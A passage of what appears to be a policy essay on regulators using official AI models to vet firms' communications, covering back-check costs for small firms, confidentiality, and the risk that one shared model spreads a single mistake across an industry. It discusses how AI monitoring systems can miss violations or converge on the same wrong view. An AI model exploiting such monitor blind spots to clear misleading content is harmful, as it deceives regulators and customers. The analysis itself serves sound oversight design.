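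### Cost, confidentiality and shared mistakes

Back-checks are a proportionally greater burden on a small firm, because the sample size hardly depends on how many messages the firm sends. If two reviewers spend ten minutes each on 190 messages, they need about 63 hours. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) notes that Hong Kong's guidance on AI applies to all licensed firms, including those with only two days of compliance support a month. For such a firm, 63 hours is about a third of a year's support. But if 50 small firms used the same untuned model, the regulator could test it with one shared sample of about four messages from each. A firm that wanted its own tuned version would pay for its own sample. The shared sample would test the model but give little evidence of whether any one firm was withholding facts.

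Confidentiality is a stronger objection to some controls than to others. Secret tests don't require the firm to hand over its model's weights, and adverts are public once sent. Customer records and unreleased products are more sensitive. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's AI system could receive such information on condition that no human official reads it unless a dispute arises. That would encourage firms to ask for advice but rule out random human back-checks. A compromise would let a few reviewers, bound by secrecy, read only the sampled cases.

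The remaining objection is that one official model could spread one mistake across an industry. Barr fears a "model monoculture" in banking, in which banks neglect their own risk management and crowd into the assets that the Fed's models favour. If 20 lenders planned the same misleading offer and checked it with unrelated models that each miss 16% of violations, about 3 models would clear it and 17 would block it, and the disagreement would alert the regulator. With a single official model, there is a 16% chance that the offer would be cleared for all 20 lenders, with no disagreement to alert the regulator.

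Private vendors might not provide much more variety. Reed and colleagues warn that monitoring systems trained on overlapping data could converge on the same wrong view without coordination. An official model at least lets the regulator correct every firm's judge at once, if somebody discovers the mistake. To make discovery more likely, the regulator could run a sample of cases through a model from a different family and have people read some of the messages that both models clear.
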